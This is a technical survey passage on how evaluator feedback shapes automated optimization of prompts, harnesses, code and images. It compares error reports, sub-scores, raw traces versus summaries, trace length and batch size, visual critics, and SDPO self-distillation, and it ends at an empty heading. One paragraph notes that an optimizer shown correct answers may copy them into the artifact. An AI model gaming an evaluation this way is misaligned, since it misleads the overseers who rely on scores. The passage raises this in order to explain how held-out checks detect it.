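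Some evaluators return different reports depending on how far an attempt gets. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues' evaluator for GPU programs first compiles the code. If compilation fails, the optimizer receives the compiler's message with a line number. If the program runs but computes the wrong values, the optimizer receives the actual and expected outputs. If the program is correct, the optimizer receives its speed relative to PyTorch's version. A score alone could be zero for both a missing bracket and a subtle arithmetic mistake, which need very different repairs.

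The location in an error report is only a place to start looking. Compilers often flag the line where the code becomes invalid, which can come well after the mistake. A speed ratio gives no location, so an optimizer with a correct but slow program has to guess which operation is slow unless the evaluator also profiles the program.

One search in *optimize_anything* was for instructions that would help a coding agent work on a software library, and the final instructions include guidance on reading such reports. According to these instructions, the agent should respond to a crash by starting from the first entry in the error's call history that belongs to the project's own code. When a test returns the wrong value, the agent should compare the expected and actual values to find the function that produced the wrong one.

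Other reports show how events unfold over time. In one of the scheduling problems, the policy had to finish a job before a deadline by choosing between cheap servers that can disappear and reliable ones that cost more. The evaluator returned the periods when cheap servers were available and a timeline of which servers the policy used. The final policy counts consecutive checks that find no cheap server and stops waiting sooner when the deadline is close. A report of only the total cost would have given little reason to add that counter.

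Some advice contains no more information about the run than the score does. Nie and colleagues had a language model write machine-learning programs and attached fixed advice to ranges of the validation score. On one task, every program that scored below 0.5 received the suggestion to "Try better feature engineering and preprocessing", whatever was wrong with it. Such advice can still help because it passes on what the engineer knows about the task.

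Evaluators also differ in whether they reveal the correct answer. For competition mathematics, the *optimize_anything* evaluator returned the model's reasoning along with the correct answer, which makes it easier to find the step that went wrong. But the optimizer may then copy answers into the artifact, for example by putting the number 1,420 in a prompt. Testing each revision on examples whose answers the optimizer hasn't seen would expose this.

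### Sub-scores instead of a total

A total score can hide how two prompts differ. Suppose one prompt scores 1.0 for listing rows and 0.4 for wording, while another scores 0.7 for both. Their totals are equal, but the first prompt needs work only on its wording.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the value of this extra detail on a prompt for a task called Facility Support Analysis. In one search the evaluator returned only the total score, and in the other it also returned a score for each aspect of the answer. The search with sub-scores reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts, while the search with only the total needed about 600. On the test set, the final prompts scored 86.32 with sub-scores and 82.5 without, so sub-scores improved the speed of the search much more than its end result.

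Some of the speed may have come from choosing better candidates to revise, because *optimize_anything* can also use sub-scores to build its Pareto frontier. That would help the search even if the optimizer never read the sub-scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't report repeat runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Full reports for programs

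The same paper compares full reports with bare scores on two programming tasks. For the GPU programs, some searches worked on each problem separately, and others shared candidates across problems.

| Task | Measure | Full report | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Share of the best score | 100% | 93.96% |
| Graphics programs, separate searches | At least 10% faster than PyTorch | 32.3% | 12.9% |
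| Graphics programs, separate searches | Mean speed relative to PyTorch | 4.11× | 1.15× |
| Graphics programs, shared search | At least 10% faster than PyTorch | 40% | 0% |
| Graphics programs, shared search | Mean speed relative to PyTorch | 1.15× | 1.03× |

The full report did best in every comparison, but the mean speedup of 4.11 is misleading. Ten of the 31 programs (32.3%) were at least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch, and those ten must have averaged more than 10 times PyTorch's speed for the overall mean to reach 4.11. A few extreme results probably account for most of that figure. The increase from four fast programs to ten is a better measure of what the report contributed.

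For circle packing, 93.96% of the best score is about 2.48. With the full report, GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, reached 2.512. If the score-only search used one of the larger models, as the main experiments did, then removing the report lowered the score about as much as switching to GPT-5-nano did.

Neither comparison shows which part of the report helped. The report on graphics programs included excerpts from technical documentation, which give the optimizer general knowledge rather than a diagnosis of its code. The circle-packing report combined positions, overlap distances and boundary violations with a rendered image. The researchers would have had to remove the other parts one at a time to find out whether the overlap distances alone were enough. As with the sub-scores, the paper reports no repeat runs.

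### Why summaries can lose the useful detail

Meta-Harness tested the content of feedback by running three versions of its search on text classification, a task in which the harness receives labeled examples one at a time and stores what it needs to classify later ones. In every version, the agent could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. One version added summaries written by a language model, and the full version gave access to the raw execution traces.

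| What the agent could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat the model without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With raw traces, the median harness was better than the best harness from either of the other versions. Summaries barely changed the median and lowered the best result. Both restricted searches scored below the 44.2% that came from rewriting the starting harness independently each time, so on this task scores and summaries gave no visible advantage over having no feedback.

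These accuracies were measured on the examples used during the search, so they overstate how well the harnesses would do on new ones. Lee and colleagues also tested only one kind of summary and don't report repeat searches for each version. A more careful summary, or one written with a particular question in mind, might keep more of what the agent needs.

Still, summaries generally cause trouble because whoever writes one has to decide what matters before anyone knows the cause of the failure. A reasonable summary of the faulty invoice would be "call A left out one row, so the total was 180 too low". It wouldn't mention the page break, because nothing in a single run suggests that the layout is important. After ten failures, the optimizer would have ten summaries about missing rows, but it would need the original invoices to find that every missing row came just after a page break.

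The log from Meta-Harness's search on command-line tasks contains a real example. When the coding agent declared a task finished, its harness showed it a checklist and set a flag to record this. Any further command cleared the flag, so an agent that ran a command to check its work and then declared the task finished again would get the same checklist. On one task, agents that had effectively solved the problem spent another 30 to 60 steps in this loop.

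"The agent wasted steps on verification" would be an accurate summary of those runs and would suggest telling the agent to verify less. The trace shows the order of events, and we can use it with the code to find the two lines that cleared the flag. But the harness without those two lines scored below the starting harness. The detailed trace allowed a precise diagnosis of the problem but couldn't show what else removing them would affect.

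Raw traces are practical only if the optimizer can search them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the stored files were usually far larger than the agent's context could hold. In the search on command-line tasks, only 6% of the files the agent opened were score summaries. The evaluator can therefore store everything and let the optimizer choose which small part to read as it searches.

### A matching table that is not a replication

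*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) appears to confirm the Meta-Harness result. It extends the search to the combined goals of accuracy, safety and low token use. An appendix gives the best accuracy on text classification as 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with added summaries and 57.0% with full traces.

These numbers probably don't come from a separate experiment. Two of them are Meta-Harness's best accuracies rounded to whole numbers, and 34.9% is its median for summaries, although the appendix labels all three as best accuracies. None of the five versions of MoMHa that the paper defines received summaries. The paper also uses a different text-classification dataset, on which the full MoMHa harness averaged 73.0% across 12 models, so a best result of 57.0% with full traces would be strange. Without an explanation of how the figures were obtained, they shouldn't count as a second test.

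Mukherjee and Tanjim ran their own test, which gave a much weaker result. They compared the full system with a version in which a single number combining the three goals replaced the traces for individual examples.

| Measure | With traces | Single number only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over 17 sets of tasks | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Text classification | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety, from 0 to 1 | 0.781 | 0.754 |
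| Tokens per example | 572 | 640 |

The version with traces did better on 10 of the 17 sets of tasks and worse on 7. On one set about checking factual claims, it scored 73.6%, compared with 84.2% without traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim argue that traces matter most for safety, where a harness must refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. But the advantage came from only one of the three safety sets, in which the requests could endanger someone's physical health. Traces raised the score on that set from 66.7% to 75.5%, while the version without them scored slightly higher on the other two.

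The tasks may explain part of the difference between the two papers. A MoMHa harness handles each example separately, often with one or two model calls, so the example and the wrong answer may already show most of what happened. A Meta-Harness classifier builds a memory over many examples, and a poor decision about what to store can cause an error much later, so a trace can add more information.

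MoMHa's optimizer also starts with a file of suggested strategies and common mistakes for each set of tasks, which could make traces less necessary. The evidence for this is mixed. When Mukherjee and Tanjim emptied these files for two sets of tasks, the combined score for accuracy, safety and token use fell by 6% on one set and rose by 20% on the other.

### The program the feedback has to improve

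How useful a report is also depends on the artifact the optimizer is revising. If the invoice system is one long function, the optimizer can rearrange it freely, but every revision may break parts that worked. If it consists of several functions, a revision can leave most of them unchanged, but they still have to work together.

Nie and colleagues tested this with two contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Trace's OptoPrime optimizer started either from one function covering the whole machine-learning program or from separate functions for steps such as preparing the data, choosing features and training the model. Both versions came with equivalent written guidance and the same kind of feedback. They ran each version five times, with 20 revisions per run.

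In a contest to predict house prices, the single function's best program beat 75.6% of the entries on the leaderboard, compared with 54.6% for the separate functions. The single function also had a lower average prediction error, at 0.135 against 0.147.

In the other contest, Spaceship Titanic, starting with separate functions made almost no difference to accuracy. The average was 79.69% with separate functions and 79.65% with a single function, and the best programs reached 80.43% and 80.00%. Their leaderboard positions differed more, with the best programs beating 86.6% and 72.7% of entries, because many entries had nearly the same accuracy. The experiment gives good evidence that the starting structure mattered for house prices, but little that it mattered for Spaceship Titanic.

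### Longer traces and larger batches

An engineer also has to choose how many steps of a run to show the optimizer. Nie and colleagues' Atari experiments, which split evenly between short and long traces, are a fairly extreme test of this choice. In one condition, the optimizer revised the game-playing program after seeing a single action and its reward. In the other, it saw between 25 and 400 steps before each revision, depending on the game. Both conditions had 20 or 30 revisions, so by the end of a search on Pong, the optimizer had seen about 8,000 steps with long traces and 20 with short ones.

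Even so, the single-step version did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, while longer traces did better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix. Nie and colleagues suggest that delayed consequences explain the result in Space Invaders, where a player has to coordinate shooting with dodging. The long traces for that game had only 25 steps, so showing an action's consequences doesn't necessarily require showing the whole game.

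The other choice is how many examples to show at once. If the optimizer sees only one faulty invoice, it may write a rule that fits only that invoice. If it sees five, it can look for a common cause, but it also has more text to read and may try to fix several unrelated problems in one revision.

Nie and colleagues compared batches of one, three and five examples on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The optimizer revised a prompt and the function that extracts the final answer. Each search used 15 training examples, 10 validation examples and 15 revisions. The accuracies below are averages over three searches.

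| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 18.3% | 6.3% | 19.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Linguistics puzzles | 14.9% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| Causal understanding | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 53.7% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 17.7% | 23.8% | 15.4% |
| Movie recommendation | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Board-game rules | 34.1% | 27.8% | 27.6% |

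Batches of one and three each did best on three tasks, and batches of five did best on two. Larger batches often improved faster at first but then stopped improving. Every search had 15 revisions, so the optimizer received the results of 75 attempts with batches of five and only 15 with batches of one. Batches of one still had the highest average over the eight tasks, at 37.4%, compared with 35.7% for five and 32.4% for three.

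Individual rows are weak evidence. On ambiguous pronouns, batches of three did far worse than batches of one or five, for no obvious reason. The test sets were reasonably large, usually with at least 175 questions, but each setting had only three searches. On matching brackets and ambiguous pronouns, the gap between the two best settings is smaller than the standard error of either. Choosing the final prompt with only 10 validation examples adds more noise.

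The best batch size for a task also changed with the software. On causal understanding, a version built with the LangGraph library improved from 42.5% with one example per batch to 49.3% with five, while a version built with DSPy fell from 47.2% to 27.8%.

### All three choices on terminal tasks

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Nie and colleagues tested 18 combinations of starting program, trace length and batch size. The optimizer, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrote a harness that Claude Haiku 4.5 used to carry out command-line tasks. The harness started as either one file or four modules. The optimizer saw 1, 5 or all 35 training tasks at a time, and the first 10%, the first half or all of each trace.

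The best combination on TBLite, the benchmark used for the search, completed 80% of the test tasks. It started from a single file and used half of each trace and batches of five. Changing only the trace length lowered the score to 47% or 40%, and changing only the batch size lowered it to 47% or 53%. The researchers conclude that performance is sensitive to each of these choices.

But each score comes from one run on 15 test tasks, so 80% means 12 tasks and 40% means 6. The 18 combinations averaged 53%. If all of them had been equally good, with a 53% chance of completing any task, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 11, so luck alone could account for the spread. Measuring sensitivity from the best of the 18 results makes the problem worse, because that result was probably partly due to luck, and almost any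 change would then look harmful.

The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark, give another reason for caution. The combination that completed 12 of 15 tasks on TBLite completed only 4 of 15 on Terminal-Bench. The best combination on Terminal-Bench completed 6 of 15, starting from four modules and using complete traces. Changing the TBLite winner's batch size changed its Terminal-Bench score by at most one task.

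Changing the starting harness had a larger effect. With half of each trace and batches of five, a search that started from the existing harness Mini-SWE-Agent completed 5 TBLite tasks, while one that started from Terminus-2, another existing harness, completed 12. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it was only one task on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Dividing a fixed amount of context

Trace length and batch size compete for the same space, because the optimizer's context can hold only so much text. Nie and colleagues approximate the number of tokens it needs as

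C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L)

Here c_code is the size of the artifact, B is the number of tasks shown, and L is the number of steps shown from each. Each task adds a fixed amount, c_task, for things such as its instructions, and each step adds c_step.

Suppose the artifact takes 5,000 tokens, the fixed cost is 1,200 per task, and each step takes 100. With a budget of 65,000 tokens, 60,000 remain for the tasks:

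| Steps per task | Tokens per task | Tasks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6,000 | 10 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 42 |

Cutting the traces from 48 steps to 8 triples the number of tasks. Cutting them from 8 steps to 2 removes most of what was left of each trace but adds only 12 tasks, because the instructions now take up most of the space. The best balance between trace length and number of tasks should therefore depend on how much space the instructions take compared with a step.

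The paper's rule is to show about two-thirds as many steps as the fixed cost would pay for:

L* ≈ (2/3) × (c_task / c_step)

In the example, the fixed tokens would be enough for 12 steps, so the rule suggests 8. The trace then uses 800 of each task's 2,000 tokens, or 40%. If the instructions took 7,600 tokens instead, the rule would suggest about 51 steps, and only four tasks would fit in the same budget. About ten trial runs of the starting harness are enough to estimate these token counts.

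The fraction comes from experiments and has no theoretical basis. Nie and colleagues chose it using TBLite, where it gives about 8 steps, and applied it to DeepSWE, a set of longer software-engineering tasks, where it gives about 51. They tested three combinations of trace length and batch size at each of five budgets on each benchmark. The table shows how far, on average, different ways of choosing among the three combinations fell short of the best one. The final column, calculated from the paper's full results, shows the expected shortfall for a random choice.

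| Tested on | Two-thirds rule | Longest traces | Largest batch | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| TBLite | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 0.060 |

On DeepSWE, the rule's choice always scored within 0.008 of the best, but the alternatives also scored close to the best. On average, the rule beat a random choice by about one task out of the 53 in the test set.

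For the reverse test, Nie and colleagues chose the fraction on DeepSWE and applied it to TBLite. They got almost the same fraction, 0.68, which again gives about 8 steps. At four of the five budgets, this choice was within 0.003 of the best score. At 65,000 tokens, however, 13 tasks with 8 steps each produced a harness that scored 0.441, far below the 0.626 from 6 tasks with 31 steps each. The rule is a sensible first guess for an engineer who can't test several settings, but one exception in ten budgets justifies checking a longer trace when possible.

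A larger budget didn't reliably help either. On DeepSWE, raising it eightfold, from 60,000 to 480,000 tokens, improved the best score from 0.237 to 0.267, a gain of less than two tasks. On TBLite, the best score came at 65,000 tokens, and the score was lower with nearly four times as many. These optimizers received everything in a single prompt, unlike Meta-Harness's agent, which could choose what to read.

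### Which examples to show

The budget formula treats all tasks as equally informative, but they rarely are. If the optimizer has already seen two invoices that lost a row after a page break, a third adds little. An invoice that lost a row in the middle of a page would be more useful, because it would show that page breaks can't be the only cause. A long invoice that call A read correctly would also be more useful, because any explanation has to account for that success.

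*optimize_anything* leaves this choice mostly to chance. It shows the optimizer two or three examples at a time so that each revision can focus on a few problems. It relies on later batches to cover the rest.

An evaluator that reports on each example separately lets the optimizer choose which examples to examine. When the goal is to reduce token use, Mukherjee and Tanjim instruct their agent to find the 20% of examples that use 80% of the tokens. The agent then reads the traces of those examples to find the model call that uses the most tokens. In one search on text classification, it found that the harness could skip its second, verifying call whenever the first answer was decisive. This cut the average from 521 tokens per example to 164, with an accuracy of 86.0%. Average token use alone would have shown that the harness used many tokens, but not that an often unnecessary call was responsible.

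## Images as feedback

Some faults are visible only in what the user sees. Suppose the invoice system shows its reply on a web page. The page's code puts the total at a fixed position, and on a narrow phone screen the last digit falls beyond the edge, so the customer sees 1,42 instead of 1,420. Every value in the execution trace is correct and the program runs without errors, so the evaluator has to look at the page to find the fault.

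A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can do this. The same loop works whenever the artifact is code for something visible, such as a web page, a chart, a drawing or a 3D model:

1. A renderer, such as a browser, turns the code into an image. A 3D model may need images from several angles, and an animation may need several moments.
2. A vision-language model compares the image with the request, or with a picture of the desired result.
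3. The optimizer receives the image, a written critique, a score or some combination of these, and revises the code.

### The picture, a critique or a score

An image of the output preserves its layout, including faults that nobody thought to check for. But the optimizer has to detect a fault, such as a missing digit, by itself and work out which line of code caused it. Small details can also be lost when the model encodes the image. *Render-in-the-Loop* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawing system that encodes each 224-by-224-pixel image as only 49 tokens, one for every 32-by-32-pixel patch.

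A written critique, such as "the last digit of the total is missing", identifies the fault, and even an optimizer that accepts only text can use it. But the critique may omit details of the image that the optimizer needs for the fix. If it doesn't mention a label just to the left of the total, the optimizer may cover that label when it moves the total left to fit the missing digit.

A score of 70 out of 100 is enough to choose between two versions of the page, but it doesn't show where the problems are. A page with a missing digit could also get the same score as one with ugly colors.

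Text can also describe layout exactly if a program measures it. A browser can report that the total extends 12 pixels past the edge of the screen, which is more precise than most critiques. However, a developer has to decide in advance what to measure.

### A pelican on a bicycle

Agrawal and colleagues used *optimize_anything* to test a rendering loop on four subjects. Three were SVG drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle, an octopus playing a pipe organ and a sloth steering an excavator. SVG describes shapes as text. The fourth was a 3D unicorn, which the optimizer built by writing code for computer-aided design (CAD) software.

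They divided each subject into visual aspects, 12 for the pelican and 4 for the unicorn. In each call, the evaluator rendered the artifact and had a vision-language model rate one aspect from 0 to 100. The search could therefore keep a drawing with an excellent bicycle and a poor pelican and build on it later. For the unicorn, the evaluator took three screenshots from evenly spaced angles and also passed them to the optimizer.

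The optimized pelican scored 0.726, compared with 0.330 for a drawing the model made in one attempt. The same kind of judge guided the search and gave the score, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. Five human raters unanimously preferred the optimized version of all four subjects, which is better evidence of improvement.

However, the raters compared the results of a long search with single attempts. Drawing many pelicans and keeping the best might also have beaten a single attempt, and no version of the search ran without images. It is therefore unclear how much the images contributed, although the experiment shows that the whole loop works.

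### Screenshots against text on the same task

In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They collected 984 tasks in which a model has to write a desktop application from a description and pictures of the desired windows. Their system, VF-Coder, has one agent that operates the finished application and looks for faults, another that fixes the code, and a third that coordinates the other two.

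The experiment compared three versions, all using Gemini 3 Flash. All three received the pictures of the desired windows, but they differed in whether the agents also received screenshots of the application they had built.

| Finding faults | Fixing faults | Tasks completed | Visual score (0–1) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | 24.79% | 0.519 | $0.135 |
| Screenshots | Written bug report | 27.64% | 0.539 | $0.196 |
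| Screenshots | Bug report and screenshot | 28.29% | 0.558 | $0.206 |

Using screenshots to find faults added about 28 completed tasks. Also giving a screenshot to the agent that fixed the code added only about six more, which could be chance, but it raised the visual score as much as using screenshots to find faults did. A written report seems to have been nearly enough to get an application working, while the screenshot helped with its appearance.

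The 28 extra tasks can't all be credited to images, because the agent that used screenshots could also click buttons and type into fields, while the text-only version could only read code and run commands. Some faults appear only after a click, and a text description of the window after each click might also have revealed them.

The scoring was more independent than in the pelican experiment. Scripts checked whether the right elements appeared and whether buttons worked, and a separate image model compared the layouts. The paper reports success rates for each type of check, but the middle version's rates for colors (66.95%) and clicks (73.64%) are identical to those of Cursor CLI, a rival system. At least one of those rows probably contains a copying error.

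Text was still the better feedback for crashes. Without any debugging, 25.2% of the applications failed to start. Cursor CLI, which relies on text, reduced this to 1.6%, while the full version of VF-Coder reduced it to 4.5%.

### What a visual critic adds to a score

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared critiques with scores as feedback for a model that writes web pages. One version of the training method scored screenshots of the page and used the score as a reward. The full method also let the model ask for a critique and revise its page, up to three times. The critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received screenshots from three moments so that it could judge animations.

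The table gives average scores out of 100 on 300 tasks. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the final scoring, so the gains are less likely to reflect only the critic's preferences.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.59 | 21.04 |
| Trained on the screenshot score | 24.89 | 21.67 |
| ReLook, revising without screenshots or critic | 25.44 | 22.32 |
| ReLook, revising with the visual critic | 27.88 | 23.08 |

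The last two rows use the same trained model, so the difference between them shows the gain from using the critic during revision. That gain was 2.4 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. The critic also raised the average time per page from 18 seconds to 123.

But the critic is about ten times the size of the models it advised. A model that large might have given useful advice from the code alone, and Li and colleagues didn't test a critic without screenshots. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) also doesn't establish whether the critic needed images. In that study, a visual critic improved web pages in every round, while revising without any critique achieved little. The critic's advice also made the code slightly worse, probably because the advice focused on what was visible on the page.

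Good critiques didn't guarantee good revisions either. In ReLook, a new page often scored lower than the one before it, so training accepted only revisions that beat the best score so far. This rule raised Qwen's score from 25.84 to 27.88. ReLook had first penalized revisions that made the page worse, but this led the model to request feedback less often.

### When the picture becomes a number

If the goal is to copy an existing image, a program can compute the score without a vision-language model. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to reproduce images as SVG code this way. One part of their reward adjusts both images to the same average brightness and contrast, then compares them pixel by pixel:

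reward = 1 − average squared difference between pixels, limited to the range −1 to 1

A pixel comparison can penalize a slightly misplaced line more than a missing one. Suppose a drawing should contain a thin black line, and the model draws it slightly too far to the right. A plain squared difference counts this as two errors, one where the line should be and one where it was drawn. Leaving the line out counts as only one error, so the drawing without the line scores better.

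The full reward reduces this problem by also comparing blurred outlines, which still overlap when a shape is slightly out of place. Another part of the reward uses image models to compare overall content. Rewards based only on pixels led to lower pixel error, but the images matched the originals less well in content.

Training with the full reward cut the pixel error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 8.60 to 4.01. A model can therefore learn a lot about position from a score, but this one needed about a million drawings. It drew each image 64 times so that the scores of the different versions could be compared.

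Liang and colleagues argue that a single score discards too much information about an image. Their system draws an SVG in steps and shows the model the unfinished drawing after each one. This didn't help models that hadn't been trained to work this way. On a set of illustrations, GPT-5's error on a measure of perceived difference rose from 0.345 when it wrote the whole drawing at once to 0.388 when it drew in steps and saw the drawing after each one.

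The models had to draw in steps as well as use the pictures, and the test didn't include a version with steps but no pictures, so we can't tell which change did the harm. The models also could only add shapes, so they couldn't remove an early mistake even when a picture revealed it. An optimizer that can rewrite the whole file might make better use of the same picture.

The pictures helped once the model was trained with them. On the same illustrations, a Qwen model that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned with the unfinished drawings had an error of 0.193, compared with 0.318 for one fine-tuned without them. Drawing with them took 1.5 times as long, almost entirely because the model wrote more text. Rendering took only 0.04 of the 43 seconds per drawing.

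### From a place in the picture to a line of code

A vision-language model can make mistakes at several points in the loop. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studies this for diagrams written in TikZ, a drawing language. The model may accept a wrong diagram, which ends the loop too early, or reject a correct one, which can lead to a harmful edit. It may also correctly detect an error but give advice too vague to use.

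Even when a remark about a picture is correct and specific, the model has to find the right code to change. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), some participants building charts with AI showed the model where a fault was on the page by marking it on a screenshot instead of describing it. Others pointed the model to the code by giving it the faulty element's identifier, which they looked up in the browser's developer tools.

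Researchers have built both ideas into automatic systems. *VisEditBench* (2026) tests whether models can correct a chart's code from an image of the faulty chart, a copy marked up by a person, or an image of the desired chart. Its agent first finds the code that probably caused the fault. Because many edits have more than one reasonable solution, it then renders several possible corrections before choosing one.

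*LiveWorkspace* (2026) converts the desired page and the current page into structured descriptions in the same format. A program can then list the differences and link each one to a place in the code. For the invoice page, the result could be an entry with the total's desired position, its current position and the line of code that sets it. This method keeps the layout information the optimizer needs for the repair, as long as the system reads both pages correctly.

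### A visual judge with a gradient

In all these loops, the artifact is code, so no gradient can pass from the image back to the text that produced it. A video generator is different because it computes pixels through a chain of smooth operations. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses this to train a generator with a vision-language model's answers:

1. The method prepares questions about each video, such as whether it matches its caption and whether the motion is physically plausible. Each question has a fixed reference answer, consisting of "yes" or "no" and a short explanation.
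2. The generator makes a video, and the vision-language model calculates how probable each word of the reference answer is for that video.
3. Backpropagation finds how the pixels should change to make the reference answer more probable, then how the generator's weights should change to produce those pixels. The vision-language model's own weights stay fixed.

The explanation is therefore a target, and no optimizer has to read it and decide on an edit. The researchers tested whether its content matters by replacing each explanation with one of the same length from another example that had the same yes-or-no answer. The table shows the results on VBench-2.0, a benchmark for generated video.

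| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 |
| Yes or no only | 53.30 |
| Yes or no with a shuffled explanation | 52.47 |
| Yes or no with the right explanation | 55.38 |

Shuffled explanations did worse than answers alone, so the gain from the right explanations can't come from their length. The first three scores come from single runs, but the full method's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.26 over three runs.

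However, the explanations helped little on their own. For questions about motion and picture quality, the vision-language model also received a real video that matched the caption. Explanations added 2.08 points to the score with these videos, but only 0.13 without them.

Another test measured how much of the gradient fell on the damaged parts of a video. The researchers added blur, noise or frozen frames to about 10% of each of 200 videos. With the full method, the damaged parts received 25% of the gradient, compared with about 13% with yes-or-no answers alone.

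The choice of questions also affected how much of the gradient fell on the damaged area. When the damage was in a background that the caption didn't mention, questions about whether the video matched the caption put hardly more of the gradient there than chance would, while questions about picture quality put more than twice as much there as chance would.

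## Training a model's weights on text feedback

Reading an error message can change what a language model would write next. Gradients can't pass back through the message as they can through a video, but the model's predictions are smooth functions of its weights, so training can use the difference between its predictions with and without the message.

Suppose the developers of the invoice system can train the model behind call A. After the model lists the rows of an invoice, they add the feedback "a row is missing after the page break" to its context and record how its predictions change. Then they train it to make the changed predictions from the invoice alone. If this works, the model handles page breaks without the feedback or a longer prompt.

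### One number for a whole answer

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA outscored on most tasks, uses only scores. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight programs pass their tests, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs have an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25.

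Every token in a program gets the same advantage. A failing program may have only one wrong token out of 300, but training makes the other 299 less likely too. These errors partly cancel over many attempts, because harmless tokens also appear in programs that pass. If all eight programs fail, though, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### Matching a model that has read the feedback

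Hübotter and colleagues replace the single number with one for each possible token. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model with only the question in its context, writes an answer.
2. The evaluator returns feedback.
3. The self-teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its context, goes through the student's answer. It writes nothing new, but at each position it calculates how probable every next token would be.
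4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the self-teacher's.

The loss adds up the gap between the two at every position t:

loss = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the student's distribution over next tokens and q is the self-teacher's. The KL divergence is zero when they match. Training treats q as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

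Changing the weights changes each p(token) in two places, in front of the logarithm and inside it. The changes inside the logarithm add up to the change in Σ p(token), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. That leaves

∇loss = Σₜ Σ ∇pₜ(token) × log[pₜ(token) / qₜ(token)]

A step against this gradient is a reinforcement learning step in which each possible token has its own advantage:

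advantage = log[ p(token | question, feedback) / p(token | question) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes a token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. The formula has no reward term, so learning can continue when every attempt fails.

SDPO adds little time, since calculating probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one. To save memory, SDPO compares only the student's most likely tokens at each position (20 in the coding experiments) and groups the rest together.

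### "Don't include n"

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is `range(1, n)`. The answer should change right after the "n", where Qwen3-8B wrote "+" instead of closing the bracket.

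Hübotter and colleagues show the resulting advantages as colors, without numbers. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Position | Token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the function | def | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| After "range(1, n" | + | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| After "range(1, n" | ) | 0.08 | 0.85 | +2.4 |

In the real example, too, the self-teacher's predictions differ from the student's at only a few tokens. Those tokens are in the right place, even though the self-teacher saw no corrected code. With a reward of 0 for this attempt and a higher reward for at least one other in the group, GRPO would have made every token less likely, including the function's name.

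In this example, the user asked for the numbers from 1 to n, so the first answer was a correct reading of the question. Training on this feedback would push the model to leave out n for later users who want it included.

### Results on programming problems

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback was an error message with a line number, or a failed test with the expected and actual outputs. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

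SDPO was clearly better than GRPO on the larger Qwen3 models, only slightly better on the smallest ones, and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model. A small model may be unable to work out what an error message implies, in which case its self-teacher provides little useful signal. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

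SDPO can also train on a single problem that the model has almost no chance of solving. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in context. The paper's claim of three times fewer attempts is for reaching a solution in 22% of runs. The average number of attempts fell much less, from 2,180 with repeated sampling to 1,739 with SDPO.

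### Better information or better credit

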